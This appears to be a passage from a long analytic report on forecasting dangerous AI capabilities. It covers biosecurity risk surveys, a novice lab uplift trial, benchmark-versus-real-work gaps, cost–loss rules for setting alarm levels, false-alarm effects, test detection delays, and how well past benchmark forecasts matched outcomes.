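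One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which tests the ability to solve problems with virology experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if a model matched that team. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

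The forecasters' dates were therefore at least five years too late, an error that delays warnings. That doesn't show the 1.5% was wrong, because someone can misjudge when something will happen and still be right about its consequences. An expert who stood by both numbers should have raised the estimate to 1.5% when o3's result came out.

A later survey suggests that forecasters in general did not raise their estimates. Some months after o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028. The median forecast was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests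 that the first panel's conditional forecast was too high or that the second panel had not taken the test result into account.

The wording of the condition may explain some of this. A forecaster who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the score came by early 2026 can't have put the chance of the score coming by then above 20%, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That forecaster would have been surprised by the score coming that early and taken it as a sign that AI was advancing faster in general. The 1.5% may therefore include the effects of other abilities the forecaster expected to arrive with the score.

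Other studies use conditions closer to real-world harm than a written test. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate the risk of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. In its main scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and a study of operational risk also finds significant results. This would add about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic.

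| Study | Condition | Annual risk before | Annual risk if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | A model matches top virologists on the VCT | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| GovAI | The main scenario above | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues | In a laboratory trial, 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
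| Parry and colleagues | In a laboratory trial, 50% of novices succeed | 0.3% | 1.3% |

It is odd that, in the first two rows, experts thought the risk would increase slightly more if a model did well on a written test than if half of all non-experts became able to make influenza virus. This could be justified, because a model that good at solving experimental problems might also help trained biologists, who are more dangerous to begin with. But it seems more likely that the experts overestimated what the score would mean in practice.

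In the same study's scenario where half of non-experts can make influenza virus, two safeguards together lowered the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The safeguards were developers preventing people from getting around their models' protections, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A risk estimate that leaves out such safeguards will be too high if they are adopted.

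In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* applied the same approach to AI research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold. A threefold speedup meant that effective compute would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

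| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. By contrast, both groups thought they would learn little from models beating humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected it by 2027. For example, someone who is 95% sure that models will reach a score, and gives the acceleration a 20% chance, can raise that chance to at most 21% when models reach it. An indicator is most informative when forecasters disagree about whether models will reach it but agree about what that would mean.

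The experts and superforecasters disagreed about harm. METR also asked them about four extreme events, including a catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving of the world's energy use in a year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A large gap remained even under the assumption that progress sped up threefold or tenfold. The medians are imprecise because there were so few participants, but more accurate forecasts of capability clearly would not have settled this disagreement.

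### What happened when novices used the models

The best test so far of the link between biology benchmark scores and harm is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a laboratory study run in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, including three core tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual biosecurity filters switched off. The other half had only the internet.

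The available models included o3, which had already matched the top virologists on the VCT. This met the condition in the first row of the table, so the trial could show whether novices benefited. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Almost no one expected this result. The median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted a success rate of 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16% and 8%, but even they expected AI to double the success rate.

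The trial is strong evidence against those forecasts but weak evidence against a smaller effect. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. However, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in either group succeeded.

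AI may have helped modestly. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is more tentative than the main comparison. People with AI also got further on average, which would not have shown up if the researchers had recorded only final success. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

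Benchmark scores and novices' results may differ because experts write the benchmark questions. An expert knows what to ask and can often recognise a bad answer, while a novice may be unable to do either. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

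The trial left out some obstacles to a real attack, since the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work outside fixed sessions and get help from other people. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, warns in an account published by METR (2026) that trials may underestimate what models can do in practice, because people take time to learn how to use them and other companies may need months to build good tools around them.

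*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) gives a more specific reason for caution. It uses participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to reanalyze one task, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original trial had counted 56 of the people with AI as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan, so the success rate among those people was as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

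The models had often given wrong advice at this step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also handle badly written questions better. These improvements make the forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026, a median success rate of 7% with AI, look rather low. A new trial might still not find a large effect, because the people who ended up with a workable plan may also have been more skilled in the laboratory.

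So the benchmarks of early 2025 overstated how much AI would help novices that summer, and a forecaster who treats the trial as evidence about today's models will probably underestimate how much they help. The trial also covered only one route to harm. AI might help teams of trained scientists more, but Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run.

Repeating trials often enough to keep up with new models would be difficult but possible. This trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a major biology benchmark, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year and testing each new model on benchmarks in between. Forecasters could then compare scores with effects on people at several points, instead of the one they have now.

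### Benchmark tasks and everyday research

AI companies' own records provide a similar check on time horizons. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) argued that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real work. It used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how well AI agents complete tasks for the companies' own researchers. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

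Naam compared these figures with METR-style time horizons inferred from capability index scores. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was off by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools, so these problems don't explain the gap.

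Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for skilled outsiders. Experts who know a project well, like the researchers at OpenAI and Google, may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about 3 and 4 times.

The comparison is also fragile because it uses an 80% success rate. Both company figures fall in the range where METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. If the same is true of real work, a small improvement in reliability could raise the horizon from 16 minutes to an hour. The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's 46% completion rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. If that is a 50% horizon, which Naam doesn't specify, it is about 12 times as long as the one suggested by OpenAI's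 figure.

A constant gap would only delay the arrival of a capability. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a 12-fold gap means a delay of about 15 months, and a 33-fold gap about 22 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, and therefore relies on a second claim, that horizons in real work are growing much more slowly than those on benchmarks. This claim is much less well supported than the existence of a gap, because it rests on OpenAI's data from June to October, when the benchmark trend would have produced only about one doubling. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

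Other evidence supports Naam's first claim. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once, so even the completion rates overstate what agents can do alone. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's new open-ended tasks.

Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extended several benchmark trends and concluded that transformative AI was very close. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* had taken nearly the opposite view earlier that month. After METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi saw a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry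 out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can complete some tasks lasting several days, with help, and still fail one in five tasks that take 16 minutes. Zvi's forecast also depends mainly on how fast models are improving, while Naam's strongest evidence is about how reliable they are now. The company data suggest that a warning date for automated research taken directly from METR's trend will be too early, perhaps by one to two years if the gap stays constant.

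It would be a mistake to apply the same delay to cyberattacks, because attackers can pick the targets that suit their tools and abandon the rest, while a company's researchers need agents to do whatever work comes up, including the vague and messy parts. An agent that fails most of the time may still be valuable to someone who can run it against a thousand companies. In SaferAI's formula, a low P can still produce a lot of harm if A is large enough, so forecasts based on records of ordinary office work may predict harm from hacking later than it will occur.

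## Choosing the probability at which to sound the alarm

If a forecaster tells a power company that a dangerous capability has a 12% chance of arriving within six months, the company still has to decide whether 12% is enough to act on. The alarm level is the crossing probability at which someone issues a warning or begins a response. Statistics alone can't determine this level, because it depends on how much a response costs and how much harm it prevents. Neither 5%, a common significance level in research, nor 50% has any special status here.

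### The cost–loss rule

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for this choice. Let p be the crossing probability, L the average loss if the frontier crosses the threshold, C the cost of a response, and e the share of the loss that the response averts. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs C + (1 − e)pL. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C / (eL)

L has to be an average over everything that might follow a crossing, including the model turning out to be harmless. Otherwise we would be counting a high test score as an attack.

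Suppose the power company can replace its oldest control systems for $10 million, a crossing would cost it $200 million on average, and the new systems would avert half of that loss. The alarm level is 10 / (0.5 × 200), or 10%. In the earlier example, the six-month crossing probability was 3%, 12% or 24%, depending on which uncertainties the forecaster included. At 3%, the company would pay $10 million to avert an average loss of $3 million, so it should wait. At 12% or 24%, it would avert an average loss of $12 million or $24 million, so it should act.

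Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same rule to Aesop's fable, assuming that the villagers save all the sheep if they respond. Each response costs $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. If he follows this rule and judges the odds correctly, as many as 90% of his alarms could be false.

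### Disputed costs and irreversible losses

People rarely agree on C, L or e. The table changes one of the power company's figures at a time.

| Change | Alarm level | Act at 3%? | Act at 12%? | Act at 24%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| The response costs $30 million | 30% | No | No | No |
| The response averts only 20% of the loss | 25% | No | No | No |
| The loss is $1 billion | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

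Before arguing over the figures, it helps to check whether the disagreement would change the decision. If all the estimates put the alarm level between 5% and 20%, everyone would sound the alarm at a forecast of 24% and not at 3%. The figures are worth disputing only when the forecast falls within that range, as 12% does.

Part of the disagreement is about values. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) notes that official valuations of a human life range from $2.7 million in New Zealand to $12.5 million in the United States. If deaths were the only loss, switching from New Zealand's figure to the American one would lower a 10% alarm level to about 2%. The people who pay for a response may also not be the ones it protects. Closing a volcano to visitors keeps them safe but reduces tour operators' income. Similarly, an AI developer that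 delays a release bears much of the cost, while hospitals and power companies get much of the benefit. A developer that counts only its own losses will set the alarm level too high.

Some proposed rules specify the size of the loss without a probability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* describes draft legislation under which the US government could block a frontier model only to prevent harm that is both foreseeable and "imminent". The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. A 10% chance of losing $2 billion, which is an expected loss of $200 million, might therefore qualify, while a near-certain loss of $900 million would not. Because the harm must be imminent, the test is also unsuitable for responses that take years.

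The cost–loss rule minimises average losses over many decisions, which makes sense for a council that salts its roads every winter. It is less convincing for an irreversible loss, because later good luck can't make up for it. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) extends the analysis from average losses to extreme ones. A cruder approach is to give irreversible losses extra weight. If the power company multiplies such a loss by four, the alarm level drops to 2.5%, and the company would act even on the 3% forecast.

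Irreversibility also affects whether to wait for more evidence. Suppose the forecast is 12%, and the next model, due in two months, will either raise it to 28% (a one-in-three chance) or lower it to 4%. Acting now averts an average loss of $12 million and costs $10 million, so the company gains $2 million on average. If it waits and acts only at 28%, it gains $18 million one time in three, or $6 million on average, so waiting is better if no attack comes in the meantime. But if the delay halves the share of the loss that the response can avert, waiting gains only about $1.3 million. Waiting therefore makes sense when the response will still work later, but slow responses often won't.

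### False alarms, misses and lead time

Suppose a calibrated forecaster makes 100 separate forecasts for companies like this one: 40 at 3%, 30 at 12%, 20 at 24% and 10 at 60%. About 16 of the events should happen. The table gives the expected results for different alarm levels, using the original costs. For the capability index in the worked example, the last column gives the time between the alarm and the crossing if growth is steady, the threshold's position is uncertain and the index rises as expected.

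| Alarm level | Alarms | False alarms | Misses | Total cost ($ million) | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 84 | 0 | 2,560 | 16 months |
| 10% | 60 | 46 | 1 | 2,280 | 13 months |
| 20% | 30 | 19 | 5 | 2,340 | 10 months |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2,620 | 6 months |

The 10% level has the lowest total cost, as the rule predicts, even though 76% of its alarms are false. Doubling the level to 20% raises the total cost by less than 3%, so a moderate error in the alarm level does little harm if the response is quick. Lead time can matter more. If replacing the control systems takes a year, an alarm at 10% leaves just enough time, but one at 20% comes too late.

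A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows part of this trade-off by plotting the share of events that set off an alarm against the share of non-events that do. Lowering the alarm level from 20% to 10% raises the share for events from 69% to 92% and the share for non-events from 23% to 54%. A better forecasting method improves the whole curve, while the relative harm of missed events and false alarms determines the best point on it. The curve doesn't show lead time, so forecasters have to report that separately.

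US tornado forecasters have faced the same tradeoff. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how reducing false alarms led them to miss more tornadoes and give shorter notice.

When a missed event can kill people and precautions cause little disruption, many false alarms can be worthwhile. Ardid and colleagues applied a forecasting program to old seismic records from five volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimate that acting on the program's alarms would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. That figure comes from a single eruption and assumes officials would have closed the mountain at every alarm. At Whakaari in New Zealand, with five eruptions on record, they estimate a 36% reduction.

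### Do repeated false alarms make people stop listening?

If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, the cost–loss rule sets the alarm level too low. In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who comply rises with the alarm level. In the simplest version the share equals the level, so only 10% of people obey warnings issued at a 10% level. If forecasts of every probability are equally common and precautions are very cheap, the best alarm level is then 1/√3, or about 58%. The UK's national weather service, the Met Office, used 60% for its early warnings at the time. But for rare events and people who strongly dislike false alarms, raising the level saved less than 5% in the model, because forecasts with probabilities high enough for these people to act on hardly ever occur.

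Evidence on how people actually respond to false alarms is mixed and comes mostly from tornado warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74% of US tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. They surveyed people within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict how common people there thought false alarms were. They also cite the economists Simmons and Sutter, who found that high false-alarm rates in a region raised the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29% to 40%.

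*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. The evidence came from four surveys with 4,162 participants, according to the abstract. But people in a laboratory experiment, who used a computer's advice to decide whether to salt roads, trusted and followed that advice less when 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The effect was moderate, and the 68% group also received nine more false alarms in total.

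Explaining warnings seems to make false alarms less damaging. In June 2026, hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated before a storm swell that did limited damage, and some commentators called the warning an overreaction. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) argues that people generally keep responding after a false alarm if they understand the basis for the warning. It recommends a public review after each event, as California requires. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) also recommends openness, but cautions that people respond less over time to hazards with many false alarms.

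The tornado studies are only a rough guide to AI warnings, which would go mainly to officials and companies who can read the reasoning behind them, and which might come once a year rather than several times a season. Grabo's account of 1940, in which French and Dutch forces ignored the last of a series of warnings, is closer in some ways and suggests that experts can tire of alarms too. Publishing the probability in advance should help, because readers can then see that most 12% warnings will come to nothing. It also lets each organisation apply its own alarm level. A review afterwards is still necessary, because a warning that leads people to prevent an attack can look just like a false alarm.

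### How testing effort affects the delay

All these calculations assume the forecaster knows roughly what today's models can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when testing is incomplete. They place danger on a single scale and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. The testers' estimate is the highest level any test has revealed. Because they assume no false positives, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

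The model's main quantity is the test sensitivity r(y), the rate at which testing detects danger at level y. It depends on how much effort testers put into tests of that difficulty. If the true level is now y and the threshold is y*, the probability that testers have noticed the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

Only tests whose difficulty lies between the threshold and a model's current level help show that the model has crossed the threshold. A model can pass easier tests without having crossed it, and it still fails harder ones.

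Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 on which danger rises by one unit per period. In most of their examples the threshold is at 5. High-effort testing is four times as sensitive as low-effort testing. The delays in the table are in periods, averaged over the threshold crossings that testers eventually notice.

| Where testers put their effort | High effort: delay | High effort: never noticed | Low effort: delay | Low effort: never noticed |
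|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the scale | 0.5 | Almost 0% | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Mostly below level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% | 1.27 | 40% |
| As above, with a threshold beyond the point where testing drops off | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% |

The low-effort delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 in the second row only because the average excludes undetected crossings. The last row suggests that extra effort on easy tests is almost useless if the dangerous level is above what they can measure.

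If testers put nearly all their effort above level 6, they notice a crossing at level 5 about one period later than if they had spread their effort evenly, and they see little sign of the rise that led up to it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier, which track the trend, and harder tests, which limit the delay in noticing a crossing. They add that starting late takes more resources, because testers must build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of how fast danger is rising.

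In the model, if testing is equally thorough at every level, the estimate soon settles at a fixed distance below the truth, about 0.5 units for high effort and 2 for low effort. A trend fitted to these estimates has the right slope but gives dates that are too late. If progress of one unit takes six months, the low-effort dates are a year late, which would use up nearly all of the 13 months of lead time in the earlier table. If testing drops off at higher levels, the distance keeps growing and the fitted trend flattens, so progress seems to slow even when it hasn't.

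Bova and colleagues chose their numbers only for illustration, and they concede that nobody has yet worked out how to estimate r(y) for real tests. Real tests can also produce false positives, and danger has more than one dimension. The model is useful for deciding where to add tests, but it can't predict the delay at a particular company.

### Graded alarms and graded responses

With several alarm levels, an organization can take cheap steps early instead of having to choose between doing nothing and doing everything. Each step should begin when p exceeds its extra cost divided by the extra loss it averts. The table adds two steps to the power company's example, again with a loss of $200 million.

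| Response | Total cost ($ million) | Share of loss averted | Begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test backups and run attack drills | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Also replace the oldest control systems | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| Also disconnect the remaining systems from the internet | 40 | 80% | 50% |

Replacing the systems now begins at 11% instead of 10%, because the cheaper step has already averted some of the loss.

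Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, choose between the Met Office's green, yellow, amber and red warnings by assigning a loss to every combination of warning and weather, then picking the warning with the lowest expected loss. They invented two loss tables, one for a member of the public and one for a forecaster who fears embarrassment. If the only possibilities are severe weather and none, the public's table leads to a yellow warning at an 8% chance of severe weather, amber at 31% and red at 59%. The forecaster's table leads to no warning until 36%, then to amber, skipping yellow. When Economou and colleagues tested the Met Office's own rule on a winter of rainfall forecasts, its warnings were more like the forecaster's. An organisation that issues AI warnings should therefore publish its loss table,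 so that others can see whose losses it is minimising.

### When to test again and when to stand down

A forecast can go out of date quickly. In the worked example, the probability rises from 3% to above the 10% alarm level in a little under two months if the index rises as expected. A company that updated its forecast every six months could raise the alarm four months late.

But frequent testing can lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, because it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. After each run of post-training, the later stage of a model's training, Google DeepMind staff check whether capabilities have materially changed, and they may then run lighter versions of the full tests. It seems best to run quick tests and make a new forecast for every frontier model, and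 to run slower tests at fixed intervals and whenever the probability nears an alarm level.

An alarm also needs a rule for when to end, or it will switch on and off with every noisy result. Ardid and colleagues start a volcanic alert when the eruption forecast passes a threshold and end it only after several consecutive days below it. With a five-day requirement, the Whakaari volcano would have been under alert on 118 of 1,645 days, including the days before the December 2019 eruption that killed 22 people.

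For AI, the hold should last for several model releases instead of several days. The probability for standing down should also be lower than the probability for starting, because some of the money is already spent. If the power company has spent $8 million of its $10 million and would lose the whole benefit by stopping, finishing the job is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. The frontier can't fall, so the probability can only drop because of slower growth or new evidence about the threshold. Better defences also justify standing down, because they reduce the remaining loss.

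### Automatic triggers and triggers for review

An automatic trigger starts a response as soon as an indicator passes a set value, while a review trigger requires people to examine the evidence and decide what to do. Automatic triggers are faster, and outsiders can check whether a company obeyed them. They also guard against what Bova and colleagues call motivated reasoning, in which staff facing a deadline dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

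Review is useful because an indicator can rise for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a change of scaffold. Economou and colleagues would let a person overrule the calculated warning when it leaves out something important. Expensive automatic responses can also distort the judgment that triggers them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that such responses gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

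Anthropic has moved from automatic triggers towards review. Under an earlier policy, reaching a capability threshold triggered a higher standard of safeguards. In 2024 the company replaced one such threshold, for models able to operate and copy themselves independently, with a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the checkpoint did not commit the company to any particular action. At the threshold for automated research, the 2026 policy commits the company to pursuing goals that, according to GovAI, are explicitly not hard commitments. In November 2026, however, its chief executive proposed something closer to an automatic trigger for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Without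 an agreed measure of "much stronger", such a rule would become a review in practice.

The choice can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Extra tests and attack drills take little effort and are easy to reverse, so they can start automatically. Disconnecting control systems or halting a training run deserves a review, but the review should have a deadline, and the response should go ahead on that date unless the reviewers publish their reasons for stopping it. This prevents delay or indecision from blocking the response.

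## How well benchmark forecasts have matched outcomes

A 12% forecast is a reason to spend $10 million only if events the forecaster puts at 12% happen about that often. Very few forecasting questions about dangerous capabilities have resolved, so the best available check is how accurate forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores have been. In the best-known cases, AI improved faster than forecasters expected, but the record is short and includes cases where it improved more slowly.

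### Scoring probabilities, numbers and dates

The Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the result, works for any yes-or-no question. For its 2025 survey, AI Digest asked people how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk level in several areas by the end of that year. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three increases happened, according to Epoch AI, so the average score is

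((1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.65)² + (1 − 0.30)²) / 3 = 0.26

A perfect score is 0, and someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The respondents scored slightly worse than 0.25, mainly because of the 30%.

A reliability diagram shows calibration on its own. It groups past forecasts by their stated probability, such as 75% to 85%, and plots the share of each group that came true. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that events happened more often than forecast. Calibrated forecasts aren't always useful, though. If half of all events happen, someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time and whose 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09.

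For a forecast of a number, such as next year's best score, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most x. H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual result and 1 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every question "will the result be at most x?", and a lower total is better. Suppose two forecasters both expect 60% on a benchmark, but one has a standard deviation of 10 points and the other 20. The more confident forecaster scores better if the result is 62% (2.5 against 4.8), but worse if it is 82% (16.5 against 13.5).

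The same formula works for dates, but if the event hasn't happened yet, the scorer can calculate only the part of the integral up to today.

### How much a short record can show

If a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight happen, the observed rate matches the forecast, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Even with 80 events out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%.

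These intervals assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI benchmarks are not, because the same few new models determine most of the answers. Ten results with an average correlation of 0.3 contain about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7 independent results.

Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this. AI Digest let respondents give 80% intervals for seven of their numerical forecasts and received 906 in all. The intervals contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for AI companies' revenue. But these intervals cover only seven questions, and most people who missed on revenue missed for the same reason.

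Comparisons between forecasters can also be inconclusive. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 94% of the time.

### The 2021 forecasts and the 2022 tournament

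In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems, was then about 7%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* reports that it reached 50.3% by June 2022, close to the forecast for 2025. On MMLU, forecasters expected 57% by June 2022 and the result was 68%.

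The MMLU and MATH results were both far out in the tails of the forecasts, perhaps partly because the software limited how spread out a forecast could be. One forecaster thought a wider limit might have brought the MMLU result inside a 90% interval, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been a surprise. Forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer. Progress was slower than expected on one of them, which tests how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading images.

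Steinhardt then made personal forecasts for 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Both were fairly close to the median, but two forecasts are only limited evidence of accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

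| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the probabilities forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities should average about 50% over many questions, because results should beat expectations about as often as they fall short. The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The results aren't independent, since a model that improves at MATH probably also improves at Olympiad problems, but the superforecasters' error is too large and consistent for bad luck alone to explain.

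The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. The 95% interval for that score runs from 15% to 58%, so the forecast was probably too low, but the interval is too wide to show by how much.

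### AI Digest's surveys and AI 2027

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's 2025 survey did better. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the best score on OSWorld, a set of computer-use tasks, expecting 60% when the best model scored 72.6%. They also underestimated the score on Cybench and slightly overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, as described earlier.

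The overall FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because forecasts that were too low offset others that were too high. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. The announcement raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

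Respondents' least accurate forecast was for revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but many also assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion that run to the end of the year (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made separate forecasts in January 2026 and reported an interim score in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five areas, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing a harder one.

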